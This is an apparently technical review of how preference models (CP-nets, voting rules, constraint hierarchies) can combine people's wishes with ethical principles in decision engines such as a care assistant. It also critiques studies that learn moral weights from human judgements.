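The distance between two CP-nets depends on how many pairs of outcomes they rank differently, and a CP-net doesn't record how much any ranking matters. Suppose the care assistant has ten independent two-valued settings, and the patient and the hospital agree on nine. The tenth might be whether reminders come by voice or text, or whether the assistant warns the clinic after a dangerous double dose. The exact distance is about 0.255 in either case. With a net threshold of 0.3, the assistant doesn't warn the clinic about the double dose if the patient objects. With a threshold of 0.2, it overrides the patient's wish for spoken reminders. No threshold lets the patient choose the type of reminder without also letting the patient conceal the double dose.

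The table shows the distance between two nets that disagree on one feature, when all features are independent and p = 0.5:

| Features | Exact distance | I-CPD | O-CPD, disputed feature first | O-CPD, disputed feature last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 0.293 | 0.200 | 0.516 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.255 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.001 |

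Adding features on which everyone agrees reduces the measured distance between a person's preferences and the ethical priorities. By I-CPD, an approximation of the exact distance, a patient who wants the double dose concealed is at a distance of 0.5 when there are two features and 0.1 when there are ten. Designers could therefore weaken the ethical check just by making the nets more detailed. The approximations are also much less accurate on these nets than on random ones, and with ten features I-CPD gives less than half the exact distance.

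O-CPD partly solves this problem. If the designers put the double-dose warning first and the form of the reminders last, a disagreement about the warning has a distance of about 0.5 and one about the form of the reminders has a distance of about 0.001, so a threshold can separate them. But each feature then counts twice as much as the next, which the designers may not have intended. They also can't always put the most serious feature first, because a feature has to come after its parents in the CP-net.

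Two nets can also be close and still disagree about the decision the assistant has to make. Suppose a patient agrees with the whole consent net except that the patient prefers to stay unnamed when the assistant shares the record. The exact distance is only 0.17, which is below a net threshold of 0.2, so the assistant follows the patient, asks for consent and sends an unnamed record. But if the hospital forbids unnamed records because staff might file them under the wrong person, the patient's favorite outcome is forbidden. The distance is small because it counts many agreements about situations that won't arise, and these outweigh the one disagreement that affects this decision.

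The calculation is the same even when the ethical net itself is wrong. In a later chapter, *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues propose measuring a person's distance from their community's ethical principles. If a hospital's net always ranked sharing records above asking permission, a patient who insisted on consent would count as unethical. Rossi and Mattei acknowledge that principles differ between cultures and change over time, and leave open who should decide on them.

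### Strict priority and hard constraints

According to *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, ethical principles should override a person's preferences when the two conflict. The threshold method doesn't guarantee this, because below the net threshold the person's preferences prevail in every conflict. A strict ethical priority does guarantee it, because the person's preferences then decide only among ethically undominated outcomes.

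Giving the ethical net strict priority can leave the person with almost no say. When all eight outcomes are available, the consent net has a single best one, so the patient's preferences don't affect the decision. They matter only where the ethical net leaves a choice. For example, the hospital's two rules about consent requests left two options that the net can't rank: a named notice after asking and an anonymous notice without asking. The patient dislikes questions and wants anonymity, so these preferences would decide in favor of the anonymous notice. Designers who want to respect patients' wishes therefore have to leave gaps in the ethical net on purpose.

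Hard constraints suit the ten-settings example better. A rule that the assistant must warn the clinic about any dangerous double dose removes every outcome in which one is concealed, and the patient still gets spoken reminders. The rule works regardless of how many other settings there are or how far apart the nets are. But the designers have to foresee every serious breach, because the engine treats everything they haven't forbidden as equally acceptable.

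A reasonable design would rule out grave breaches with hard constraints, and otherwise go down the person's ordering to the first outcome that ranks high enough in the ethical order. The distance between the nets would play no part in the decision, but it could still help people spot problems. Loreggia and colleagues give the example of comparing a hiring committee's preferences with diversity guidelines. If a large distance only prompts someone to review the committee's choices, an error in the estimate wastes a little time. In the care assistant, the same error could conceal a double dose.

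## How are the preferences and principles of a group combined?

A decision about a missed dose may involve a patient, relatives, a nurse and several software agents, each with their own preferences and ethical views. Greene and colleagues warn that a voting rule that combines only the members' preferences may choose an outcome that breaks ethical principles. They propose replacing it with a *fusion* of preferences, moral values and principles, which would stop the preferences from overriding the principles. They don't define this operation, but they mention several points where ethics could enter a group decision, and the choice between these points can change the result.

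### Where ethics enters the vote

Suppose a patient, two relatives and a nurse decide what the care assistant should do. The relatives and the nurse find silent sharing easiest and dislike asking, because the question upsets the patient.

| Who | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two relatives and the nurse | share silently | withhold | ask, then share |
| Patient | withhold | ask, then share | share silently |
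| Ethical principles | ask, then share | withhold | share silently |

Without any ethics, silent sharing wins by three votes to one. Greene and colleagues ask whether the principles could be treated as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent, or should limit the possible results instead. A diagram in Rossi's slides adds an ethical ordering for each member and a shared one for the group. In this example, these placements give different decisions:

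| Where ethics enters | Decision | What the placement permits |
|---|---|---|
| As one extra voter | share silently, by 3 to 2 | a majority can outvote the principles |
| In each member's ordering, before the vote | depends on the members' consciences | a majority that doesn't hold a principle can break it |
| As a limit that forbids silent sharing | withhold, unanimously | the group may choose anything not forbidden |
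| As a shared ordering with strict priority | ask, then share | preferences only break ethical ties |

Giving the principles extra votes doesn't help much, because they are sure to win only if they have more votes than all the members together, and then the members' votes no longer matter. Greene and colleagues also imagine a group in which some agents apply simple rules, others make limited cost-benefit calculations, and the group decides by weighting their verdicts. A principle can lose in such a group too, as a norm can when Hosobe and Satoh treat norms as voters.

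If members build ethics into their own orderings, the result depends on how many of them hold the principle. Withholding wins if the nurse and one relative move silent sharing to the bottom of their orderings on ethical grounds, but it ties with silent sharing if only the nurse does.

The shared ordering overrules all four people, who prefer withholding to asking. This may be right if the missed dose is dangerous, but it is hard to justify for a vitamin supplement. A limit on the result seems the better default, because no vote can override it and the group still decides everything else. But the group then needs a voting procedure that respects the limit, and the most familiar procedure may not do so.

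### A rule that every member obeys and the group breaks

Three members of a hospital committee vote on three safeguards. Each safeguard takes staff time, but a rule requires the committee to keep at least one.

| | Ask the patient | Nurse reviews messages | Keep a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | keep | drop | drop |
| Member 2 | drop | keep | drop |
| Member 3 | drop | drop | keep |
| Majority | drop | drop | drop |

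The committee drops all three safeguards even though every member obeys the rule. A group can therefore violate a principle even when it was built into every member's ordering before the vote.

In *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation* (2013), Grandi and Endriss describe this pattern in abstract form and work out which rules the group's decision satisfies whenever every member's votes do. When an odd number of members vote separately on each yes-or-no feature, majority voting preserves a rule in this way exactly when the rule is equivalent to a list of "this or that" conditions with at most two parts each. Majority voting therefore preserves "ask or withhold", which has two parts, but can violate "keep the first, second or third safeguard", which has three.

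In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2014) gives a short proof. To break "ask or withhold", one majority must vote against asking and another must vote for sharing. Two majorities of the same group always have a member in common, and that member would have broken the rule. Three majorities need not have a member in common, so this argument fails when a rule needs a condition with three or more parts. Such a rule forbids some combination of values that would become acceptable if any one of them changed. If three members each depart from this combination on a different feature, all three obey the rule, but each value in the combination still has the support of at least two of them, so the majority chooses the forbidden combination.

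The care assistant's original hard constraints pass this test. One allows the patient's name only on a shared record, and the other forbids sharing a named record without asking. The second has three parts, but together the constraints are equivalent to "no name unless the record is shared" and "no name unless the assistant asks", each of which has two parts.

When the consent form carries the patient's name, the constraints fail and three undominated options remain: ask and share the named record, ask and withhold the record, or share an unnamed record without asking. If three members each vote for a different option, separate majorities favor asking, sharing and leaving the patient unnamed, a combination the form makes impossible. Courts can have the same problem. In Grandi's example, one majority of judges finds that there was a valid contract and another finds that the defendant broke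 it, but a majority finds the defendant not liable.

Rossi's slides suggest that if one member adopts a more moral ordering, the group's choice should become more moral too. Majority voting on separate features can instead make it less moral. Suppose members 1 and 2 vote to keep the log and member 3 votes for nurse review, so the log stays. If member 2 then switches to asking the patient because it is an even better safeguard, each safeguard has only one vote and the committee drops all three.

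### Repairing the vote

The committee could lower the number of votes that a safeguard needs, called its *quota*. If a group of n members must keep at least one of k safeguards, the quotas must add up to less than n + k, a condition given by Endriss (2011) in *Binary Aggregation with Integrity Constraints*. The group drops every safeguard only if each one falls at least one vote short of its quota, so the total number of votes is at most the sum of the quotas minus k. Under the condition, that is less than n, which is impossible because every member casts at least one vote.

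Here n + k is 6, and three quotas of 2 add up to exactly 6. If one vote is enough to keep "ask the patient", the sum is 5 and the rule holds. But any single member can then impose that safeguard. Quotas also can't satisfy every pair of rules. If the budget covers at most two safeguards, a similar count shows that the quotas must add up to more than 6, so no quotas from 1 to 3 satisfy both rules.

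The committee could also vote on the safeguards one at a time and keep the last one if the first two fail, but then whoever sets the order chooses the safeguard.

A better repair is to compare whole packages and choose the permitted one that disagrees least with the members' votes. Dropping all the safeguards produces only three disagreements but is forbidden. Keeping just one safeguard, whichever it is, produces four, and every other package produces more. The result is a three-way tie, which fairly reflects the votes. This method works with any rule.

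When a group decides several issues at once, there can be too many possible packages of outcomes for its members to rank. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) mentions that Californians voted on eleven referenda on the day of the 2012 presidential election, which made 2,048 packages possible. CP-nets let members state their preferences more compactly, but the group still has to combine the nets.

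### Combining CP-nets one feature at a time

The quickest method is to vote on one feature at a time and fix each result before the next vote. This requires an order of features that puts parents before children in every member's net. If such an order exists, each feature has two values, the tables are complete and the number of members is odd, then no majority prefers another outcome to the result. A majority that did would also have preferred that outcome's value at the first feature where it differs from the result, and would have won that vote.

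Lukasiewicz and Malizia call the shared order quite a restrictive requirement. Suppose the assistant can phone the patient, tell the patient's daughter and tell the clinic, in any combination. Three members have these preferences:

| Member | Would rather not | If the assistant doesn't | If the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tell the clinic | contact the other two | leave the other two out |
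| 2 | phone the patient | contact the other two | leave the other two out |
| 3 | tell the daughter | contact the other two | leave the other two out |

Each net has a different feature at the top, so no order suits all three. If the members just vote for the values in their favorite outcomes, every contact wins by two votes to one. The assistant then contacts everybody, which all three members rank last.

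### Voting on whole outcomes

Rossi, Venable and Walsh introduced the *mCP-net* in 2004. It keeps all m members' nets and uses them to vote on whether one outcome is better than another. Malizia describes four voting rules. The table shows how difficult each rule is when features have two values, nets have no cycles, and the number of paths between any two features is limited.

| Rule | One outcome beats another if | Comparing two outcomes | Finding out whether any outcome is unbeaten |
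|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | every member prefers it | NP-complete | there always is one |
| Majority | more than half the members prefer it | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Max | its supporters outnumber its opponents and also outnumber the members who can't compare the two | Θ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₃ᴾ-complete |
| Rank | it is fewer improving flips away from the members' favorites, in total | polynomial time | there always is one |

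The classes with Greek letters probably lie above NP. A program that could instantly solve any NP-complete problem could compare two outcomes quickly under the max rule, but it might still need an exponential search to find out whether any outcome is unbeaten under the majority or max rule. These are worst cases, and a committee deciding on twelve two-valued features has only 4,096 outcomes to check.

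Both voting methods give sensible results in the example. Pareto voting rejects only the outcome in which the assistant contacts everybody. Majority voting leaves three outcomes, and in each the assistant contacts exactly one person.

Rank voting is the only one of the four rules under which every comparison is quick, and its winner is contacting everybody. In a net without cycles, the number of flips from an outcome to a member's favorite is the number of features in which the two differ. Contacting everybody differs from each favorite in one feature, so its total is 3, the lowest of the eight outcomes. Rank voting is not immune to the paradoxes of voting by feature, although Lukasiewicz and Malizia write that voting on whole outcomes is. Their claim is true of the Pareto and majority rules they study.

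Under majority voting, every outcome can lose to another. Suppose three members rank outcomes A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Grandi shows that this is the same failure as with the safeguards. The group has broken the rule "if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C", a condition with three parts.

### One net for the whole group

Ali, Yang and Zilles (2023), in *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets*, look for a single net that is close to all the members' nets, so that an engine doesn't have to store and consult every one. Their method compares nets only on pairs of outcomes that differ in one feature, because a program can read the ranking of such a pair straight from a table, whereas the distance between a person's net and an ethical net covered all pairs. For each member, the method counts the pairs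 that the new net ranks differently, then adds up these counts. It can minimize the total one table at a time.

Under the table closest to the three members' tables for phoning the patient, the assistant should phone only if it contacts neither the daughter nor the clinic. This table differs from the members' tables three times. The closest tables for the other two contacts follow the same pattern, and all three tables together leave the same three outcomes as majority voting. But each feature now depends on the other two, which creates a cycle that no member's net contained.

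The closest table can also be very large. If eleven members each make sharing depend on a different feature, their tables have 22 rows in total, but the majority's table needs 2^11 = 2,048. No fast method can write out an exponentially large table, so researchers approximate it. The simplest method is to adopt, for each feature, whichever member's table has the fewest disagreements. The guarantees below apply to two-valued features and complete tables. Each gives the largest possible ratio of the method's disagreements to the minimum.

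| Method | Guarantee | Nets covered |
|---|---|---|
| Best member's table | 2 | all |
| Best member's table | 4/3 | no two members' tables for a feature share a parent, and the tables meet a symmetry condition |
| Best member's table | 4/3 | each feature has at most one parent |
| Best table for any one member's set of parents | 2, and never worse than the best member's table | all |

The third row comes from *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets* (Ali, Ogundare and colleagues, 2025) and covers all tree-shaped nets and some nets with cycles. The 2023 paper leaves open whether 4/3 holds in general for the method in the last row.

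The contact example reaches the 4/3 limit. Each member's table for phoning has four disagreements with the other two members, and the minimum is three. The members' tables therefore tie, as do their tables for the other contacts. An engine could take "never phone" from member 2, "never tell the daughter" from member 3 and "never tell the clinic" from member 1. Every table would be within the guarantee, but the assistant would tell nobody about the missed dose, although each member ranks three outcomes above that. The guarantee covers the ranking of pairs rather than the decision, and Ali, Yang and Zilles say they are not looking for the best joint outcome. A group that needs a single decision should therefore vote on whole outcomes when there are few enough features to allow it.

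### Should a group vote on ethical principles?

Someone has to choose the shared ethical ordering or the limit on the result. The argument for a vote is that no accepted authority can make this choice, and that the people an engine affects have a better claim to make it than its programmers. Rossi and Mattei point out that principles vary between cultures and change over time, which also supports a vote, since a group can vote again when its principles change.

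The argument against voting on principles is that popularity doesn't make a principle right, and that many principles exist to protect people from a majority. In the first example, three of the four people want to share the patient's record without telling the patient. If the same four can vote on whether consent matters, the three can outvote the patient, so requiring consent offers no protection. Voting on each principle separately can also produce a set of principles that no member holds, as it did with the safeguards.

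Majority voting is most worrying when people vote on a rule that blocks something they already want. A hospital could avoid much of this problem by having a broader body, including patients, vote in advance on complete sets of rules. It could also exclude certain matters from the vote, such as a competent patient's say over their own record. Somebody would still have to decide which matters to exclude, and deciding that by vote would again expose those protections to the majority.

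Even well-chosen rules will sometimes fail. Greene and colleagues draw on Aristotle's idea that laws occasionally give an unacceptable result or don't cover a case. A good judge then needs *equity*, the ability to correct or supplement the law. They leave open how to build this ability into a machine. Until someone works that out, a group that votes on its principles should also name a person who can override the engine's decision.

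## Can weights and preference tables be learned from human moral judgements?

The weights and tables discussed so far came from designers, ethics boards or votes. Researchers have also tried to learn them from people's judgements about particular cases, so that nobody has to choose a numerical weight for consent. These methods do fairly well on their own tests, but people still have to choose the features before the learning starts, and the moral judgements a model learns to predict may be mistaken.

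### Asking people about queue-jumping

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* collected judgements about queue-jumping directly from people. In 2020, the researchers recruited 407 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about one kind of queue, either at a deli (12 scenarios), for a bathroom (7) or at airport security (6). At the deli, for example, one customer has dropped a soup spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich. Participants answered yes or no to whether each person could skip the queue.

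They also gave numerical answers to seven questions about each scenario. Four were about how the queue-jumping would affect the people waiting as a group, the first person in line, someone in the middle and the last person. The other three were about how it would affect the queue-jumper, what would happen if everyone in that situation skipped the queue, and how likely the situation was on a given day.

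Approval of cutting in line varied by degrees across the scenarios, and no simple rule explains the pattern. If people had applied "no cutting in line" strictly, they would have rejected every scenario. If they had made an exception for anyone who didn't want the queue's main service, the scenarios would have split cleanly into two groups. The verdicts correlated most strongly with answers to the question about everyone doing the same. The researchers conclude that people decide when to override a rule partly by estimating consequences and partly by asking what everyone could agree to.

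The correlations could also arise because people disapprove first and then report bad effects to match. Half the participants gave their verdicts before making the seven estimates and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any scenario. The researchers suggest that people had weighed the effects before giving a verdict, but people who were rationalising might show no difference either. If the groups were equal in size, only about 50 people saw each scenario in each order, so the study would usually have missed a shift of 15 percentage points.

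The published correlations are also negative, which is odd. Higher numbers meant that people would be better off, so approval should rise with them. Presumably the researchers reversed one of the scales before the analysis.

### From a scenario to a verdict

An ordinary CP-net treats every feature as something to rank, but a person judging a queue-jumper doesn't choose between being at an airport and being at a deli. The researchers therefore extended CP-nets to *SEP-nets*, which have three kinds of feature:

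- *Scenario features* describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for skipping the queue. They have no parents and no ranking.
- *Evaluation features* hold numerical estimates, such as the harm to the last person in line. They can depend on scenario features and on each other.
- *Preference features* have ordinary CP-net tables, and can depend on features of all three kinds.

To judge the dropped spoon, a program sets the scenario features to deli and spoon, calculates the evaluations, and looks up the preferred verdict for those values. The CP-net does not rank outcomes from different scenarios against each other, so each scenario has its own best verdict.

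One version the researchers tested, SEP-Table, simplifies this considerably. For every combination of place, reason and question, it sorts the training answers into four groups by score and records the most common verdict in each group. If a participant rates the effect on the last person at −5, SEP-Table finds the group that contains −5 and takes that group's most common verdict. It does the same for five other questions, leaving out the queue-jumper's own welfare, which had no detectable effect on the verdicts. In effect, it returns the majority verdict of the six or, if they tie, the more common verdict for that kind of queue.

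Each evaluation in SEP-Table therefore produces a verdict rather than an estimate of harm, and the CP-net only counts votes. The CP-net has a single yes-or-no preference feature, so it does not use chains of flips or incomparable outcomes.

The vote also counts one concern several times, as equal weights did with the overlapping privacy norms in the data-routing example. Four of the six questions are about the people waiting, and participants answered them in much the same way. These four questions can together outvote the one about everyone skipping the queue, although that question had the strongest link to the verdicts.

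### A tie with ordinary machine learning

The researchers used *five-fold cross-validation*. They divided the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until each part had served as the test. A model had to predict a participant's verdict from the place, the reason and that participant's own estimates. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* gives these averages:

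| Model | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| SEP-Table | 78.7% | 22 milliseconds |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 78.7% | 109 milliseconds |
| SEP-SVM, a SEP-net with a support vector machine for each evaluation | 78.3% | 259 milliseconds |
| Random forest, another combination of decision trees | 76.5% | 303 milliseconds |
| Vorace, a group of neural networks | 71.7% | 182 seconds |
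| Single support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two classes | 71.2% | 6.2 seconds |

SEP-Table and XGBoost have the same accuracy, although the researchers say their model "outperforms" standard machine learning. SEP-Table's F1 score, which combines two kinds of error, is 0.002 higher, but scores varied by about 0.04 between the five tests. The SEP-nets also had two small advantages, because the researchers ran the competing models on their default settings and chose the SEP-nets' arrows after analysing all the data, including the answers they later used for testing.

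Judging by the published error rates, a program that always gave the more common verdict would be right about 58% of the time. The models did better than that, so they did learn something. The results don't include a harder comparison, with a program that gives the most common verdict for each scenario and ignores the participant's estimates, so it isn't clear how much those estimates contribute.

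SEP-Table also cannot handle a new reason for skipping the queue, because it learns separate groups for every reason. The test therefore measured how well it predicts new answers about the same 25 scenarios. This is a serious limitation, since the study's aim was to explain how people judge cases they have never seen. A better test would hold back whole scenarios from training, and then a whole type of queue.

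The researchers expect their approach to extend to other rules but acknowledge that each rule would need its own evaluation features. Queue-jumping is also an unusually easy norm to study because the harm is mostly a short delay. It is unclear whether the results transfer even from one queue to another. Verdicts at the airport differed significantly from those at the deli and the bathroom, but the reasons for skipping the queue also differed, so the location may not explain the difference.

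### Learning a CP-net by asking questions

A program can also learn a CP-net by asking one person to compare pairs of outcomes that differ in a single feature. Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, work out how many questions this takes. If every feature has two values and at most one parent, their method needs at most

2n + e × log₂(n)

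questions, where n is the number of features and e is the number of arrows. With sixteen features and fifteen arrows, that is 32 + 15 × 4 = 92 questions, although there are 65,536 outcomes.

To see how it works, suppose a nurse has the care assistant's original consent net in mind: asking is better, sharing is better after asking, and naming is better on a shared record. The program learns the naming table like this:

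1. It asks whether naming is better when the assistant asks and shares. The nurse says yes.
2. It asks the same question with both other features reversed, so that the assistant neither asks nor shares. The nurse now prefers anonymity, so naming must have a parent.
3. It asks about a case in which the assistant asks but doesn't share. The nurse prefers anonymity again. Only sharing has changed since the first question, so sharing is the parent.

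With more features, the program finds the parent by changing half of the remaining candidates at a time, so the number of questions needed to find it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The sharing table also takes three questions. The consent table takes two, because both answers are the same and the program concludes that consent has no parent. Eight questions are enough for the whole net.

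The guarantee depends on each variable having at most one parent. Suppose the nurse thinks a notice should carry a name only if the assistant has both asked and shared. The nurse's answers to the three questions about naming are the same as before, so the program again infers that sharing is the only parent. It then ranks naming above anonymity for a record shared without consent, the same mistake as at the bottom of the original net's order. The nurse's answers are all truthful, but they don't prompt the program to ask the question that would expose the error.

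Alanazi and colleagues also give a method for nets in which each feature has up to k parents. Its first questions cover every combination of values for any k possible parents, so with k = 2 it would catch this mistake. The number of questions grows at least as fast as 2^k.

If features can have any number of parents, the *VC dimension* of acyclic nets with n two-valued features is 2^n − 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of comparisons for which every possible pattern of answers fits some net. For twenty features it is 1,048,575, and a standard result implies that learning the net takes at least about 435,000 questions in the worst case. Designers who want to learn a table from people therefore have to limit the number of parents. This limit is an assumption about ethics, because it restricts how many other features the preference about each feature can depend on.

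Wrong and missing answers make a CP-net harder to learn. If a variable can have any number of parents, a single unanswered question can make it impossible to identify the net, because a row in a table may apply to only one comparison. If the number of parents is limited, the program can check an answer by asking about similar cases and taking the majority answer, provided that the errors are spread out. This would correct occasional slips, but not the errors of a nurse who consistently undervalues privacy.

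Records of past decisions are less convenient to learn from than planned questions, because real options usually differ in several features at once. Alanazi and colleagues cite a proof that checking whether a CP-net agrees with a set of comparisons can be NP-hard even when the outcomes in each comparison differ in at most two features.

### Learning how much a reason counts

Weights can be learned from cases too. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) uses a philosophical model in which facts count for or against an action with varying strength. Some facts strengthen, weaken or cancel reasons without being reasons themselves.

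In their example, you can eat a piece of cake or give it to your niece. You promised your mother that you would eat it (a reason of weight 2), and you would enjoy it (2). Your niece is hungry (3) and would enjoy it too (2), but she stole a toy earlier, which counts against rewarding her (3). She regrets the theft, which lowers that weight from 3 to 1, and your mother releases you from the promise, so that reason no longer counts. Eating the cake then scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so you should give it away. If your mother had not released you, both options would score 4 and be permissible. Unlike in a standard weighted constraint problem, good effects here can offset bad ones.

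Alcaraz and colleagues set those weights by hand. To learn weights from cases with known answers, they use a *genetic algorithm*, which improves a set of guesses by selection and random change:

1. The program starts with ten lists of weights, all set to 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 5.
2. It scores each list by how many training cases it gets right.
3. It keeps the better lists and combines parts of them to replace some of the others.
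4. It changes a weight at random here and there, then returns to step 2, for 100 rounds in total.

The genetic algorithm was tested on artificial cases. A program generated a random network of reasons with known weights, produced 500 cases from it and worked out the right answers. The algorithm learned from 200 cases and then predicted the answers to the other 300. It was right about 90% of the time with 50 considerations in the network, and more than 80% with 100.

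Much of that accuracy comes from information the program receives in advance, rather than from the weights. This information covers which facts are reasons, which actions they support and which facts modify them, and in practice experts would have to supply it. When Alcaraz and colleagues left every weight at 2.5, the model was still right in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula for combining reasons. They attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but their tables imply only 22 to 28.

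The method was also surprisingly robust to errors. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when the researchers gave 40% of the training cases a random answer. But random errors tend to cancel out, which is less likely with people's moral errors because they often lean the same way. If a hospital had consistently neglected patients who couldn't complain, a program trained on its past decisions would learn to do the same.

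Accurate verdicts don't show that the learned weights are right, because many different weights can give the same verdict. Alcaraz and colleagues knew the true weights of their artificial reasons but compared only the verdicts. In the earlier missed-dose example, learning that the short note was the right choice would show only that safety's weight is at most 2 when the other weights are 1. A learned safety weight of 0.3 would fit that case, but it wouldn't show that the hospital hardly cares about safety. Alcaraz and colleagues say their framework isn't ready for real use.

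They compare it with GenEth, an older system by Michael and Susan Anderson that derives logical principles from cases judged by experts. GenEth scores each action on features such as harm and autonomy, usually from −2 to 2, and produces a principle that people can read. It can't handle contradictory cases until someone resolves them. This is inconvenient, but when two ethicists disagree about consent, it may be better to make them discuss it than to have a program treat one of their judgements as noise.

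Researchers have also studied how programs can learn limits on behaviour. In 2019, Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf, Mattei and Rossi proposed learning ethical priorities with *multi-armed bandits*, programs that repeatedly choose among options and learn from the rewards. This might be useful in a film recommender for children, which can learn from clicks what a child enjoys, but a parent may want to rule out some films however popular they are. A limit learned from examples is less dependable than a hard constraint that the parent writes down, because the program has to infer whether a new film resembles the forbidden ones.

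### Correcting a hierarchy after a bad decision

Designers can also write a constraint hierarchy by hand and use people's judgements to correct it. Ethical norms are mostly unwritten, so a first version is likely to contain mistakes. When people reject one of the engine's decisions, designers can move constraints between levels (*preference revision*) or rewrite the constraints themselves (*content revision*).

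Suppose a care assistant ranks privacy above safety, so it sends a short note instead of the whole record after a missed dose. A doctor objects because this medicine is dangerous to miss. Moving safety above privacy would be a small edit, but the assistant would then also send the whole record for a missed vitamin. Adding "unless the missed dose is dangerous" to the privacy constraint would change fewer decisions but make the hierarchy longer, and more exceptions would probably follow.

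Reordering the constraints cannot make some corrections. If the hospital decides that the weekly summary was the right choice, no order of safety, privacy and burden will select it. The designers could instead replace each principle's penalty score with a yes-or-no constraint that the score is no higher than 2. Only the summary satisfies all three of these constraints, but the designers would have to rewrite three constraints to correct one decision. Searching for a suitable order can also take a long time, since ten constraints on separate levels have 3,628,800 possible orders.

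### Extracting principles from online comments

People's explanations contain more information than their verdicts, and language models can turn explanations into features. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 600 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts were selected for having at least 50 comments and strong disagreement.

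For each comment, the language model GPT-5.1 recorded yes or no on four points: whether the poster caused harm, meant to, showed empathy and apologised. It also rated the comment's reasoning from 1 to 5 on justification, deliberation, ethical principle, fairness and lack of bias. These ratings determine how much the comment counts:

- On harm and intent, its weight is (justification + deliberation) × lack of bias.
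- On empathy and apology, its weight is (ethical principle + fairness) × lack of bias.

The solver Z3 then finds the set of answers to the four points that minimises the total weight of the comments it contradicts, and fixed rules turn those answers into a verdict. The poster is at fault if they did harm on purpose and not at fault if they did no harm. If the harm was accidental, nobody is at fault when the poster showed empathy or apologised, and everyone is at fault otherwise.

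The system's verdict differed from the forum's in 62% of cases and tended to be stricter. Independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86% of the time. Munir and colleagues present this as evidence that weighing the quality of reasoning works better than majority voting. But their "majority" verdict, like the forum's own, is the label on the single highest-scoring comment, so the 62% doesn't measure how often the system would disagree with an ordinary majority of the comments.

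Munir and colleagues' system is itself a form of voting. Their algorithm places no constraints between the four points, so Z3 adds up the weights on each side of each point and picks the larger total. This voting is less resistant to crowds than they suggest. They say one expert comment weighted 50 would prevail over ten poor comments weighted 5 each, but that is a tie, and with an eleventh, the poor comments would win.

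The effect of a mistake in GPT-5.1's reading depends on which answer it changes. If errors lead the system to miss that the poster caused harm, it clears the poster regardless of the other answers. A mistake about an apology matters only if the harm was accidental and the poster showed no empathy. Scattered errors may cancel out across 50 comments, but consistent ones won't. For example, if GPT-5.1 mistakes calm wording for good reasoning, good arguments from angry people will consistently count for less.

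The rules can also give the wrong verdict when GPT-5.1 reads every comment correctly. They are meant to clear a poster who did no *unjustified* harm, but the "harm" feature doesn't separate justified from unjustified harm. A poster who deliberately turns away an abusive relative may have caused harm on purpose, and so be at fault under these rules. This could explain some of the system's strictness. All four features also describe only the poster, so the system can't really tell whether "everyone" was at fault. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that they left out consent, differences in power and the history between the people involved, all of which a care assistant would need to consider.

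### From predicting verdicts to being right

A model that predicted people's moral verdicts perfectly would still give wrong answers wherever people are wrong. The preprint of the queue study describes its work as *descriptive ethics*, the study of what people think is right, and not as an account of what is right.

People's judgements have some bearing on what is right. Philosophers routinely test moral theories against considered judgements about cases, and nobody has a way to measure rightness without relying on such judgements. Queueing is also partly a convention, so if nearly everyone at a deli is happy for a customer to fetch a clean spoon, their agreement helps a great deal to make it acceptable. The queue study is therefore close to the best case for treating a model that predicts people's judgements as a guide to what is right.

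The case for learning from survey answers is much weaker for the care assistant. Even if 80% of people surveyed would tell a patient's daughter about a missed dose, their approval doesn't replace the patient's consent. The survey may still help by showing that the hospital's confidentiality rule will surprise families, who will need an explanation.

Similar doubts apply to tests of language models. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of these models. Many of the weaknesses they found also affect small symbolic models, but not all:

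| Finding in the 69 papers | Does it apply to learned weights and tables? |
|---|---|
| Almost all present cases with the morally relevant features already picked out | Yes, and more strongly, because an engine receives nothing except chosen features |
| 68 assess verdicts, and only 33 ask for justifications | Yes: a model can predict verdicts well with the wrong weights |
| 52 compare verdicts with a reference answer, and only 10 ask whether a verdict is reasonable | Partly: it applies when a program learns one answer for everybody |
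| 3 test whether a model recognises that it needs more information | Yes: an engine won't ask about a feature that nobody included |
| 66 use fixed test cases, which newer models may have seen in training | Mostly no: a table learned from a survey contains only the survey's answers |
| 13 test whether users can steer a model towards different moral views | Less: a designer can edit a weight or a row directly |

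Snoswell and colleagues use the term *moral sensitivity* for the ability to notice which facts in a situation are morally important. None of the learning methods here requires it. The queue researchers wrote the reasons into their scenarios, Alcaraz and colleagues gave their program the full network of reasons, and Munir and colleagues chose four features for every conflict on the forum. A good test would give a system a patient's full message history and check whether it detects that the patient once asked the clinic not to contact the daughter.

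Reference answers are a problem because reasonable people can disagree about a moral question. The queue study partly avoids this by predicting each participant's own verdict, so the model can be right about two people who disagree. But a real assistant still has to choose one action, such as telling the daughter or not telling her, even when people disagree about which is right.

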